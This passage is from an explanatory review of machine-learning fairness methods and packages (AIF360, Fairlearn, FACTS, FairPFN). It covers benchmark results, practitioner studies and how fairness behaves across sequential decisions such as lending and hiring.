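SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness) and SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance) go further and train a model to treat similar people alike. Both come from work by Mikhail Yurochkin and colleagues, and AIF360 added them in version 0.6.0, according to its release notes. AIF360 takes the algorithms from inFairness, which depscope's *inFairness* page describes as a package for training and auditing individually fair models in PyTorch, a library for neural networks.

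Both methods need a distance that ignores differences related to the sensitive attribute. One way to build it is to fit a model that predicts sex from the other features, then disregard differences along the direction the model uses. Two applicants with the same grades would then count as close even if one plays a sport popular with women and the other a sport popular with men.

During training, SenSR searches near each record for the altered version on which the model makes the largest error, and trains the model to reduce that error. For example, it might change the sport in the record of an applicant who would do well, and find that the model now rejects them. SenSeI looks for the altered version whose prediction differs most from the original's, and adds a penalty for the difference. Because this penalty compares two predictions, it doesn't need the true label, as SenSR does, and it penalizes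 unequal treatment even when the label is unknown or biased.

The record with the changed sport comes from the chosen distance, not from equations for how sex affects a person's life, so it only resembles a counterfactual. If poorer schooling lowered an applicant's test score, neither method would restore the lost points. The model would become less sensitive to test scores only if the distance gave little weight to differences in them.

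### FACTS and the difficulty of getting a better decision

According to AIF360, FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups) identifies the subgroups that have the most difficulty achieving recourse, meaning a change that would turn a refusal into an acceptance.

FACTS starts with the people a model has refused and sorts them into subgroups that share features such as age and education level. Within each subgroup, it tries changes to features other than the sensitive attribute and compares how often the same change would reverse the refusal for men and for women, or how large a change each group would need. For instance, ten more points on a test might get 60 per cent of the refused men admitted but only 20 per cent of the women.

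In FACTS, "counterfactual" refers to an edited record that gets a different decision from the model. Counterfactual fairness concerns a change of group, but FACTS keeps the group fixed and compares how often edits succeed in each group.

A rule can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. With cutoffs of 3 in group 0 and 4 in group 1, the refused applicants score 1 or 2 in group 0 and 2 or 3 in group 1. One more point would admit half of them in each group, and two more would admit them all, so recourse is equally hard for both groups. But the rule is counterfactually unfair to everyone if the score in group 1 is 6 − U. FACTS can still find a burden that acceptance rates don't show, such as one group's refused applicants being much further from the cutoff.

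### The closest methods in Fairlearn

Fairlearn's documented metrics and mitigation algorithms include no equivalent of FairAdapt or FACTS. Its closest approach to individual fairness is PrototypeRepresentationLearner, which implements a method that Zemel and colleagues designed partly for that purpose. It gives each person a new description based on their distance from a set of prototypes, so people with similar features get similar descriptions. But the developer can't limit how differently two similar people may be treated, and Fairlearn has no metric for checking this difference afterwards.

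CorrelationRemover can produce a counterfactually fair input in one special case, when X = U + A. Subtracting the part of the score X that a linear regression predicts from group A then leaves U, apart from a constant. Kusner and colleagues adjusted the law school data in much the same way, but they stated a causal assumption. CorrelationRemover removes any linear correlation with group, including one that comes from a shared cause such as family wealth.

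### Newer packages and methods

Other developers have recently built tools specifically for causal analysis of single-stage decisions. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, presented a Python library from Amazon at a 2025 workshop, with the code still described as forthcoming. The library measures unfairness but does not reduce it. The user sorts the variables into sensitive attributes, mediators (which the sensitive attribute affects) and confounders (which are associated with both the sensitive attribute and the outcome). The library can then split a gap between groups into three parts:

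- a direct effect of the sensitive attribute
- an indirect effect through mediators
- a "spurious" effect from confounders

On the Adult census data, a model was 20.3 percentage points less likely to predict a high income for women than for men. Mahajan attributes 16.5 points to a direct effect of sex and 3.9 to education and occupation. In the COMPAS data on reoffending in Florida, the model was 32.6 points more likely to predict reoffending for Black people than for white people. Of this gap, 15.4 points are a direct effect, 7.1 an indirect effect and 10.1 a spurious effect. This breakdown could help a developer decide what to investigate, but it depends on how the variables are sorted, and the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues identified also affects the Adult results.

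A similar split of equalized odds works only if the model uses no mediators, because otherwise the data do not determine the separate effects. When Mahajan removed education and occupation from the Adult model, the model predicted a low income for everyone, so there was no difference in error rates between groups to split.

For counterfactual fairness, the library requires a full causal graph, fits equations to it, and compares each person's prediction with the one they would have received had they belonged to another group. With parallel processing, the calculation takes about a second per person, or more than 13 hours for all 48,842 people in the Adult dataset.

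In the law school data, the gap in predicted grades between white and Black students was 0.978, and Mahajan attributes all of it to direct and indirect effects of race. In the individual test, however, the change was only 0.001, and Mahajan concludes that the model is counterfactually fair. With no confounders, the individual changes should average about 0.98, so the two calculations cannot both be right under the same causal model.

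*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) is a Python toolkit for clinical models that focuses on combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. Its first part measures gaps between intersecting groups. AIF360 and Fairlearn can both measure these gaps too, though Souligne and Subbian wrongly write that neither natively supports several attributes at once. The other two parts add counterfactual analyses, one for models that involve a treatment and one that changes group membership more generally.

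The second part uses error rates such as

P(S = 1 | Y₀ = 0, A = a)

where S = 1 is a high-risk prediction and Y₀ is what would have happened to the patient without treatment. This matters in medicine because a patient who was treated and stayed well may have been correctly flagged as high-risk. The counterfactual in this formula is about treatment, so equal rates would not establish counterfactual fairness with respect to race or gender.

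Souligne and Subbian tested the toolkit on a model that predicts glaucoma surgery, using American health records. Across combinations of race and gender, they found gaps of 20 percentage points in positive predictions, 33 in true positive rates and 15 in false positive rates. They then compared the results with what random assignment of group labels would produce, and the measures of unfairness were close to zero. They interpret this as a sign that the gaps were consistent with chance given patients' other data, but they urge caution because race and gender were only weakly associated with the outcome. Holding the other data constant also leaves out any effect of race or gender that passes through them, for example if worse access to care had changed a patient's medical record.

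*CausalPre* (2025) describes a pre-processing method for a criterion called justifiable fairness. The user lists "admissible" attributes, such as department choice at Berkeley, through which the sensitive attribute is allowed to affect the outcome. If every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome passes through at least one of them, a model that closely follows the data satisfies the criterion. The criterion compares distributions of decisions under different interventions, so it does not guarantee that a particular applicant would have received the same decision in the other group, as FairAdapt does under its rank assumption.

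## Benchmarks of the algorithms and studies of their users

In most tests of the packages' algorithms, researchers train models on part of a public dataset, with and without mitigation, then measure accuracy and the gaps between groups on the remaining records. Each record represents one prediction about one person. The gaps are nearly always in demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, criteria that the packages already implement.

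### The developers' first tests

Agarwal and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient on four datasets when they published it in 2018.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex, or sex and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Sex |

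Three quarters of each dataset was used for training and the rest for testing. For demographic parity, the comparison methods were separate thresholds for each group, reweighing, and relabelling, which changes the labels of training records close to the cut-off. For equalized odds, the only comparison method was separate thresholds.

Exponentiated gradient matched or beat every method it was compared with, within statistical uncertainty. Nearly every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose more on the Dutch census data. Separate thresholds left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes produced more errors than exponentiated gradient at a similar gap.

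For the package's launch, AIF360's developers ran their own comparison of nine algorithms on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. They repeated each test on 25 random splits of the data. On Adult, reweighing and optimized pre-processing shrank the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification shrank them too, but accuracy fell significantly. The two post-processors for equalized odds changed very little. The results for German Credit varied much more from split to split, as expected with such a small dataset.

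In both cases the people who tested the software had also built it, and some of the data were poor. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) rejected COMPAS because of measurement bias and other problems in how it was collected. They also rejected German Credit, which dates from 1973 to 1975 and has coding errors that make it impossible to recover an applicant's sex.

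### Separate thresholds against more complex methods

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on separate thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted these comparisons.

The first error is to compare methods that leave gaps of different sizes between groups. In the earlier example of equalized odds post-processing, with true positive rates of 80 and 60 per cent, exact equalized odds lowers accuracy in group 0 from 80 to 70 per cent. If the university tolerates a ten-point gap, accuracy in group 0 falls only to 76 per cent. A method that leaves such a gap can look better than exact thresholds simply because it removes less of the gap.

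The second error is to compare methods that start from different models. A new method built on a strong model may beat thresholds applied to a weak one, even if the new method contributes nothing. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" every model, choosing thresholds for each group that maximize the model's accuracy with no fairness constraint. Their test had five steps for each dataset.

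1. Train 1,000 models, made up of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess all of them.
3. Select the one that is now the most accurate, whatever its gaps.
4. Apply separate thresholds to this one model, once for every permitted gap in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results with the 1,000 original models on new data.

The fairness methods were exponentiated gradient, grid search and CorrelationRemover from Fairlearn, learned fair representations from AIF360, and FairGBM, a separate package. The main data were five sets of American census records, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows and four racial groups. A survey of medical spending and some variations brought the total to 11,000 models.

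In every case, separate thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within 95 per cent confidence intervals. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best, though exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Learned fair representations could reach small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

The most accurate model used CorrelationRemover on two of the five census datasets and grid search on another. Thresholds still produced the best trade-offs in those cases, but a developer who had tried only ordinary models would have started from a slightly less accurate one.

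Hardt helped invent the threshold method, so the result favors his own work, but he and Cruz have published their code and the results for every model. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the result. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that thresholds are close to optimal for equalized odds if the underlying scores are close to the best possible, and modern methods may produce such scores on tabular data like this. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

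The result also applies only to organizations that can use a person's group when making the decision. Cruz and Hardt do not claim to show that anyone should equalize error rates.

### How much the dataset matters

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven algorithms on far more varied data. The researchers collected 44 datasets, ranging from 118 to over 3.2 million records, and combined them with different sensitive attributes to get 136 scenarios. They trained 5,440 models, using five random splits of each scenario. The algorithms included learned fair representations, the disparate impact remover, adversarial training, grid search and separate thresholds.

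Many of the models differed from plain logistic regression by 0.01 or less on a given measure. When the gaps between groups shrank noticeably, accuracy often fell.

No algorithm was best in every scenario. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial training tended to rank well, but their rankings varied a lot between scenarios, and learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. For all seven algorithms, the results depended on how well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute. Differences between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes greatly affected the results of some algorithms and hardly affected those of others.

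The two benchmarks are compatible because they tested the methods under different conditions. Cruz and Hardt searched through many settings for each method and used mostly very large datasets. Simson and colleagues used one standard model, logistic regression, for all the methods that change the data or the predictions, and reduced every sensitive attribute to two groups so that all seven algorithms could run. A developer with a few hundred records and little time for tuning is closer to the conditions Simson and colleagues tested, and would learn more from testing the methods on their own data than from a published ranking.

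The choice of criterion can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) tests the original exponentiated gradient method on the Adult dataset. "EO" in the table probably means equal opportunity.

| Model | Demographic parity gap | EO gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient for demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
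| Exponentiated gradient for EO | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |

When the algorithm enforced demographic parity, it removed 90 per cent of that gap but nearly doubled the other one, which someone who measured only demographic parity would miss. The other gap probably grew because men in the data have high incomes more often than women. A model that predicts high incomes equally often for both has to apply a looser standard to women, and may then correctly identify a larger share of the women who do earn a lot.

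### Gaps on new people

A model can satisfy a criterion on its training data but fail it on new data. In the earlier example from Delaney and colleagues, Fairlearn's method, applied to a decision tree, left a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new data. They found the same problem with two other flexible models at their default settings. The gap in equal opportunity was 7.5 points for a random forest and 11.8 for a model that used data on heart attack patients. Their own toolkit, which sets thresholds on records not used in training, left gaps of 1.1, 3.3 and 2.9 points for the three models.

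Delaney and colleagues chose settings that suit their argument, since a careful developer would normally limit how closely a model can fit its training data. In another of their tests, which used Adult and demographic parity, the two toolkits' results were much closer. Fairlearn left a gap of 0.2 points with two racial groups, 0.7 with three and 3.8 with five, while the other toolkit left gaps of 0.3, 2.1 and 1.9.

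Even a correct measurement on new people is only an estimate. Suppose a university finds that it admits 80 per cent of the applicants from group 0 who would do well and 70 per cent of those from group 1. The packages would report a gap of 10 points whether there were 50 such applicants in each group or 5,000. With 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 27 points, so group 1 may not be at a disadvantage. With 5,000, it runs from about 8 to 12 points.

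*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that recommends mitigation, more data, monitoring or no action in response to a measured fairness gap. The recommendation depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant people in the smaller groups. In simulations, the rule reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2 per cent compared with acting on the measured gap alone. Fan and Wang knew the true gap in these simulations, but nobody knows the correct recommendation for real datasets, so there they could check only whether the rule's recommendation stayed the same when they resampled the data.

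### Counterfactual fairness after mitigation

None of the benchmarks described so far measured counterfactual fairness. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) measured it for exponentiated gradient, which both packages offer, as a baseline for their own method. Their method is a neural network trained on about 1.5 million artificial data-generating processes to remove the effects of a sensitive attribute without a causal graph from the user.

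They used the law school data and Adult, with an assumed causal graph for each. For each person, they generated the record that person would have had in the other group and compared the model's predictions for the two records. If someone's predicted chance of a good outcome was 70 per cent with the real record and 50 per cent with the generated one, the difference was 0.2. A counterfactually fair model would have a difference of zero for every person.

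Exponentiated gradient did about as badly as a model that guesses at random. For FairPFN, the largest differences were below 0.05 in the law school data and below 0.2 in Adult. FairPFN also had a smaller demographic parity gap than exponentiated gradient, even though exponentiated gradient was optimizing for demographic parity. Robertson and colleagues conclude that optimizing for group criteria does not produce fairness to individuals.

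The experiment supports this conclusion, but several details could have made exponentiated gradient look worse than it is:

- The predictions of exponentiated gradient are partly random. If the comparison used single yes-or-no answers instead of the underlying probabilities, some of the difference would be chance and would have nothing to do with race or sex.
- Robertson and colleagues trained this baseline without the sensitive attribute, which a model often needs in order to be counterfactually fair.
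- They assumed that nothing causes both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. As Fawkes and colleagues showed, causal models with independent background factors get the counterfactuals for Adult wrong.

Robertson and colleagues also generated 600 artificial datasets from their own equations, so they knew the true effects and did not have to assume a causal graph. On these datasets, the average effect of the sensitive attribute on predictions varied more under exponentiated gradient than under FairPFN. However, an average effect can be zero even when changing people's group would alter the decisions for many of them.

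*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) tests three of the algorithms on COMPAS: reweighing, the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, and reject option classification. All three substantially reduced the gap between racial groups. The paper then splits the remaining gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects, as Mahajan's library does. None of the three removed all of these effects.

The gap can be small even when the effects are large, because they can cancel out. If a direct effect lowers one group's rate by six points, while an indirect effect raises it by four and a spurious effect by two, the gap is zero. The paper also proves that if the strengths of the causal links in a linear model are drawn at random, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap will almost never have all three effects at zero.

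A decision can have such effects and still be counterfactually fair. The university with cutoffs of 3 and 4 treats the groups differently at the same score, which is a direct effect against group 1. Members of group 1 also score one point higher, which is an indirect effect in their favour. If X = U + A, the two effects cancel out for every applicant, so the rule is counterfactually fair. The COMPAS experiment shows that causal effects remained after group-based mitigation, but it does not show how many people would have received a different prediction had they been of another race.

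FairAdapt, the causal method in AIF360, has done better on a similar test. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) used the original R package on COMPAS to remove the direct and indirect effects of race, and no significant direct effect remained. The test relied on the same kind of causal model as the method, so it shows that the software does what it should if the assumptions hold, but not that they hold for defendants in Florida.

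In some settings, a group-based algorithm could in principle achieve counterfactual fairness. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) describes three such settings, each with a different group criterion that matches counterfactual fairness.

| Setting | Matching criterion |
|---|---|
| Measurement error in the outcome | Demographic parity |
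| Selection of people by their outcome | Equalized odds |
| Selection of people by their features | Calibration |

The paper's example of measurement error is a model that predicts reoffending. In this example, race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether someone commits one. Under the paper's assumptions, a prediction in this setting is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. A developer could then use exponentiated gradient with some justification, but would first have to know which setting applied. If people were in the data because of their outcomes, demographic parity would be the wrong criterion.

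### What practitioners do with the packages

Benchmarks assume that someone has already chosen a suitable dataset, sensitive attribute and criterion. Lee and Singh (2021) studied whether toolkits help people make these choices. They compared six open-source fairness toolkits and used interviews and a survey to find where the toolkits fell short of practitioners' needs. Among other things, practitioners wanted tools that fit easily into the way they already build models.

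Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that Fairlearn and AIF360 were among the most useful and best documented toolkits. According to Delaney and colleagues, Lee and Singh rated Fairlearn as one of the easiest toolkits to use and AIF360 as the hardest. AIF360's large collection of metrics and algorithms may make it both useful and hard to use.

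Lee and Singh asked people about their needs and past experience. Deng and colleagues, including Lee and Singh, also watched people at work. They recruited practitioners who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded, 11 completed the study. These 11 had an average of about three years of experience in machine learning.

The participants received records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools, including grades and details of family and social life, and had to predict which students would need extra tutoring. They spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model on their own. Then, in an interview of about an hour, they explored both packages, picked one and tried to use it, saying aloud what they were thinking.

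Nine of the 11 treated sex as a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. None of the seven considered that other features might stand in for those attributes, which is the mistake Kusner and colleagues warned about.

The packages also influenced what people tried to predict. Seven participants had planned to predict a quantity, such as a grade. Five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction when they saw that both packages supported it better. One explained that the switch made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example notebook. This could matter to a school, because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which students are furthest behind, as a predicted grade would.

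Most participants copied code from tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to think through what a particular metric or sensitive attribute would mean for the students. Eight mentioned that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, which they already used, and several liked a Fairlearn dashboard that displayed the results visually. Participants wanted such displays partly to explain results to managers and other colleagues without technical training. Fairlearn's developers have since stopped working on the dashboard.

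Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 finished at least one section and 21 finished all of it, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts and terms | 32 of 39 |
| Would consult legal and regulatory experts about a fairness problem | 21 of 27 |
| Their organization has a defined process for fairness | 5 of 31 |
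| Demand from stakeholders affects whether they test for fairness | 22 of 24 |
| Would look for the fastest available solution | 14 of 24 |

These numbers are too small and the respondents too self-selected to estimate how common such habits are in industry. The interviews show how some people misunderstand the packages when they first use them, but the time limit and the unfamiliar school system may have encouraged shortcuts. Participants worked alone, though many said they would normally consult experts on education or law. The documentation has changed since 2022. Above all, no school used the models to allocate tutoring, so the study could not show whether either package led to fairer decisions.

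Many fairness tools also fall out of maintenance. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, looked at recent activity in 62 code repositories and found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of them. Code copied from an old tutorial may then stop working or leave out better options published since.

Both the benchmarks and the user studies suggest that the fairness criterion should be chosen with the particular case in mind. On Adult, enforcing demographic parity nearly doubled another gap, and a participant who copied that setting from an example would have had no reason to check for this. Separate thresholds did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests, but they work only if the organization keeps each person's sensitive attribute and uses it in the decision, yet most of the people Deng and colleagues watched believed that fairness meant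 removing the attribute.

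## What analysis and simulation show about fairness over a sequence of decisions

The benchmarks evaluate each prediction in isolation, but many real decisions come in a series. Decisions that each treat two groups equally can combine into an unequal result, even if none of them changes anyone's circumstances. A decision can also change a person's later situation, so a rule that meets a fairness criterion now may widen the gap between the groups later.

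### Two tests that each pass half of both groups

Suppose a university sets two tests and admits only applicants who pass both. Half of each group passes each test, so each test satisfies demographic parity. In group 0, the same people pass both tests. In group 1, the results are independent, so someone who passes one test has an even chance of passing the other.

| Result, per 100 applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 |
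|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 50 | 25 |
| Pass only the first | 0 | 25 |
| Pass only the second | 0 | 25 |
| Pass neither | 50 | 25 |

The university admits 50 per cent of group 0 and 25 per cent of group 1. If it admitted everyone who passed at least one test, group 1 would have the advantage instead, by 75 per cent to 50.

A developer who ran Fairlearn or AIF360 on each test separately would find no gap. The 25-point gap appears if the developer enters the final admission decision as the prediction. A gap also appears on the second test if only those who pass the first test sit it, because it then passes everyone from group 0 and half the people from group 1.

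*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a milder version. Everyone in a uniform group has a 75 per cent chance of success with each application. In a mixed group, half the people always succeed and half have a 50 per cent chance, so the average is also 75 per cent. If everyone applies twice, on average 93.75 per cent of the uniform group and 87.5 per cent of the mixed group succeed at least once. The two tests are the extreme case, since people in group 0 either always pass or always fail.

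Dwork and Ilvento don't regard every such gap as a real injustice. In their example, a second application brings all applicants closer together, and the gap between the weakest and the strongest falls from 50 points to 25. A group criterion can therefore fail even when individual fairness holds.

Individual fairness can also fail when decisions are combined. Suppose two applicants differ enough in qualification to justify chances of 50 per cent and 1 per cent at any one university. If both apply to two universities, their chances of at least one offer are 75 and about 2 per cent, which widens the gap from 49 points to 73. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair university preserves individual fairness if the existing universities' offers are fair taken together, everyone already has at least an even chance of an offer from them, and the new university also gives everyone at least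 an even chance. Few selective universities would give every applicant that high a chance.

In another of their examples, a university's admissions office admits ten students with equal academic records. Two can pay the fees from family money or a scholarship, and eight need help. The financial aid office offers every student a full package with the same probability, say one half. Both offices have treated the ten alike, but two students can certainly afford to attend and the other eight have only an even chance. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately is not enough to determine whether the whole is fair.

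### Hiring in two stages

Equal opportunity sometimes does carry over from the stages to the whole. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, study an employer that chooses whom to interview and then hires from among them. Let Y = 1 for people who would do the job well. The overall true positive rate in group a is then a product:

P(hired | Y = 1, A = a) = P(interviewed | Y = 1, A = a) × P(hired | interviewed, Y = 1, A = a)

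If both factors are equal across groups, their product is too. But the first factor is about people who would do the job well, and an interview panel may judge something else, such as the quality of a résumé.

Suppose 100 people in each group would do the job well, but only 90 of them in group 0 and 50 in group 1 have a good résumé, perhaps because nobody showed the others how to write one. The employer interviews 80 per cent of the people with good résumés in each group and nobody else, then hires half of the capable people it interviews. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own measure, but the employer hires 36 of the 100 capable people in group 0 and only 20 of the 100 in group 1.

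A later stage cannot always repair this. Bower and colleagues note that if only one or two people from a minority reach the interview, hiring all of them may still not be enough. They also show that a later stage can cancel an early correction. In their example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs, and the employer interviews 20. If capable minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview and the hiring stage is neutral, the expected number of minority hires is 0.5. If the hiring stage then favours the majority to the same degree, that number falls to 0.2, the same as if there had been no correction.

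An employer may also lack the data to check. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which decision makers learn more about fewer candidates at each stage and don't know who was a good choice until the end. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) considers records in which Y exists only for people who passed every stage. The employer in the example would never learn that 50 people in group 1 with poor résumés were capable.

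### How a loan changes a credit score

The decisions discussed so far have left people's abilities and finances unchanged. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study what happens when decisions change them. Moritz Hardt, a coauthor, helped introduce the equal opportunity criterion.

In their main example, a bank decides who gets a loan from a credit score x. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses points. The average change in group j is

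Δμ(j) = Σ over scores x of π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends at that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change for a borrower. People who don't get a loan keep their score.

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

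which is zero when p is two thirds. A loan to someone with a repayment probability of 0.8 raises their expected score by 30 points, and a loan to someone at 0.6 lowers it by 15.

Suppose a disadvantaged group is split equally among five repayment probabilities. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first, then to progressively riskier ones.

| Share of group with a loan | Repayment probability of the last fifth added | Expected change in their scores | Average change for the whole group |
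|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +7.5 | +12 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −15 | +9 |
| 80% | 0.5 | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −60 | −10.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the last column plotted against the first the "outcome curve". It rises while the bank adds people above two thirds, then falls, and here it crosses zero at a lending rate of about 82 per cent. Lending to people below two thirds lowers their expected scores, but the group's average score falls below its starting level only when their losses outweigh the safer borrowers' gains.

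If a default costs a bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a bank that only wants profit lends when the repayment probability is above 0.8, its break-even point. It lends to the top fifth of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. Under that assumption, maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score, though the group can gain less than it might have under another policy.

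Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. If that share is 40 per cent, the disadvantaged group's average score rises by 12 points, slightly more than under profit maximization. At 60 per cent it rises by 9 points, less than under profit maximization. At about 82 per cent it stays the same, and at 90 per cent it falls by 4.5 points. The bank is most likely to choose a very high share when the other group is much larger and has much better scores, because it then earns more by suiting the share to that group.

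Equal opportunity can lead to the same three results. For this group, a true positive rate of 52 per cent means lending to 40 per cent of people. A rate of about 89 per cent leaves the average unchanged, and a rate of 95 per cent lowers it by about 6 points.

Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. Suppose 40 per cent of that group repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, while the other group splits evenly between 0.9 and 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.8, the bank lends to 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 50 per cent of the other, but it reaches 86 per cent of the disadvantaged group's repayers and 56 per cent of the other's. Unless the disadvantaged group makes up most of the population, the most profitable way to equalize the shares of repayers who get loans is to lend to only about 26 per cent of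 the disadvantaged group. That group's average gain then falls from 21 points to about 14. Demographic parity cannot have this effect when the profit-maximizing bank already lends to a smaller share of the disadvantaged group.

Liu and colleagues find no general rule for which criterion is better. Each can help in a case where the other does harm.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. They set the population at 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white, and compared three lending rules.

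When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Equal opportunity and profit maximization both raised it, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three rules lowered the group's average score. A bank facing such losses lends very cautiously, so a fairness criterion can lead it to make loans that would help the borrowers.

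Liu and colleagues used real scores and default rates but simulated the loans. They chose the figures of 75 and 150 themselves and did not follow anyone's score after a lending decision. The experiment shows that demographic parity could do harm under plausible conditions, but not how often it has.

The case for fairness criteria is stronger when a bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay. The bank then lends that group too little, so a fairness criterion has more room to raise lending without lowering scores. For example, if the bank puts someone's probability of repaying at 0.6 but it is really 0.75, a loan would raise that person's expected score by about 19 points.

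Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the comparison between groups. The bank would maximize the disadvantaged group's average score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the table, the bank would aim to lend to 40 per cent of the group. Unlike equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates, this approach requires a reliable model of how loans change scores.

### Applying a criterion at every step

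The model in this work covers a single step, but later papers, including *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), often cite the work as evidence about repeated decisions. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used simulation to extend the analysis to many steps. They released their code as ML-fairness-gym, which Google describes as a set of components for building simple simulations of the long-run effects of automated decisions.

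*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists four environments in the gym:

- a bank that decides on loans by apparent creditworthiness
- an agency that divides its attention between sites where incidents may occur
- colleges whose applicants can improve their apparent qualifications at a cost, for instance through preparation courses
- a health authority that allocates vaccines during an epidemic

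In the lending simulations, D'Amour and colleagues compared a bank that maximized profit with one that also equalized true positive rates at every step. The second bank gave the disadvantaged group more loans, but the gap in creditworthiness between the groups widened. This is the over-lending that Liu and colleagues had described, repeated over many rounds.

Equal true positive rates at every step also failed to produce equal rates over the whole simulation. For example, in its first year a bank might lend to 80 per cent of the people in each group who would repay, and in its second year to 50 per cent.

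| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: loans / people who would repay | 80 / 100 | 40 / 50 |
| Year 2: loans / people who would repay | 25 / 50 | 50 / 100 |
| Both years | 105 / 150 (70%) | 90 / 150 (60%) |

Equal opportunity holds in each year, but more of group 1's good applicants came in the stricter year, so an auditor who pooled the records would find a gap of 10 points.

The results also depend on what the researcher measures. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) ran a similar lending simulation, with baseline rules that seem to come from D'Amour and colleagues. The rule that equalized true positive rates made a large profit and was the fairest, as measured by the gap in true positive rates. The rule enforces a small gap by design, so this result does not contradict the widening gap in creditworthiness. The rule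 was also given information about the simulated world that a real bank would not have.

ML-fairness-gym is a tool for studying unfairness, not for repairing a developer's own model, although the lending study did include a rule with a fairness constraint. The original code relies on an interface that is now deprecated, according to *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), which rebuilt the environments.

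### Feedback as a causal model

Simulations like these are hard to compare because each has its own assumptions about how decisions change people. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, write several of them as structural causal models, the kind of model that also defines counterfactual fairness. Their simplest version has four parts:

1. The sensitive attribute A affects a person's starting situation X₀, such as a credit score.
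2. At step k, the decision T_k depends on the current situation X_k and possibly on A.
3. The next situation, X_(k+1), depends on X_k, T_k and A.
4. Unobserved background factors enter each equation.

Suppose that approval raises a score, refusal lowers it, and the bank uses the same cut-off for everyone. If one group starts with lower scores, the bank refuses its members more often, their scores fall, and so it refuses them even more often. The bank can cause this feedback loop without using A.

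To compare lending rules, Creager and colleagues use what they call a policy intervention, which replaces the equation for the decision and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the model of Liu and colleagues, they substitute the cut-offs for profit maximization, demographic parity or equal opportunity, then recalculate the bank's profit and each group's average change in score. The test for counterfactual fairness changes the sensitive attribute instead of the decision rule, so a rule could pass it and still lower everybody's scores.

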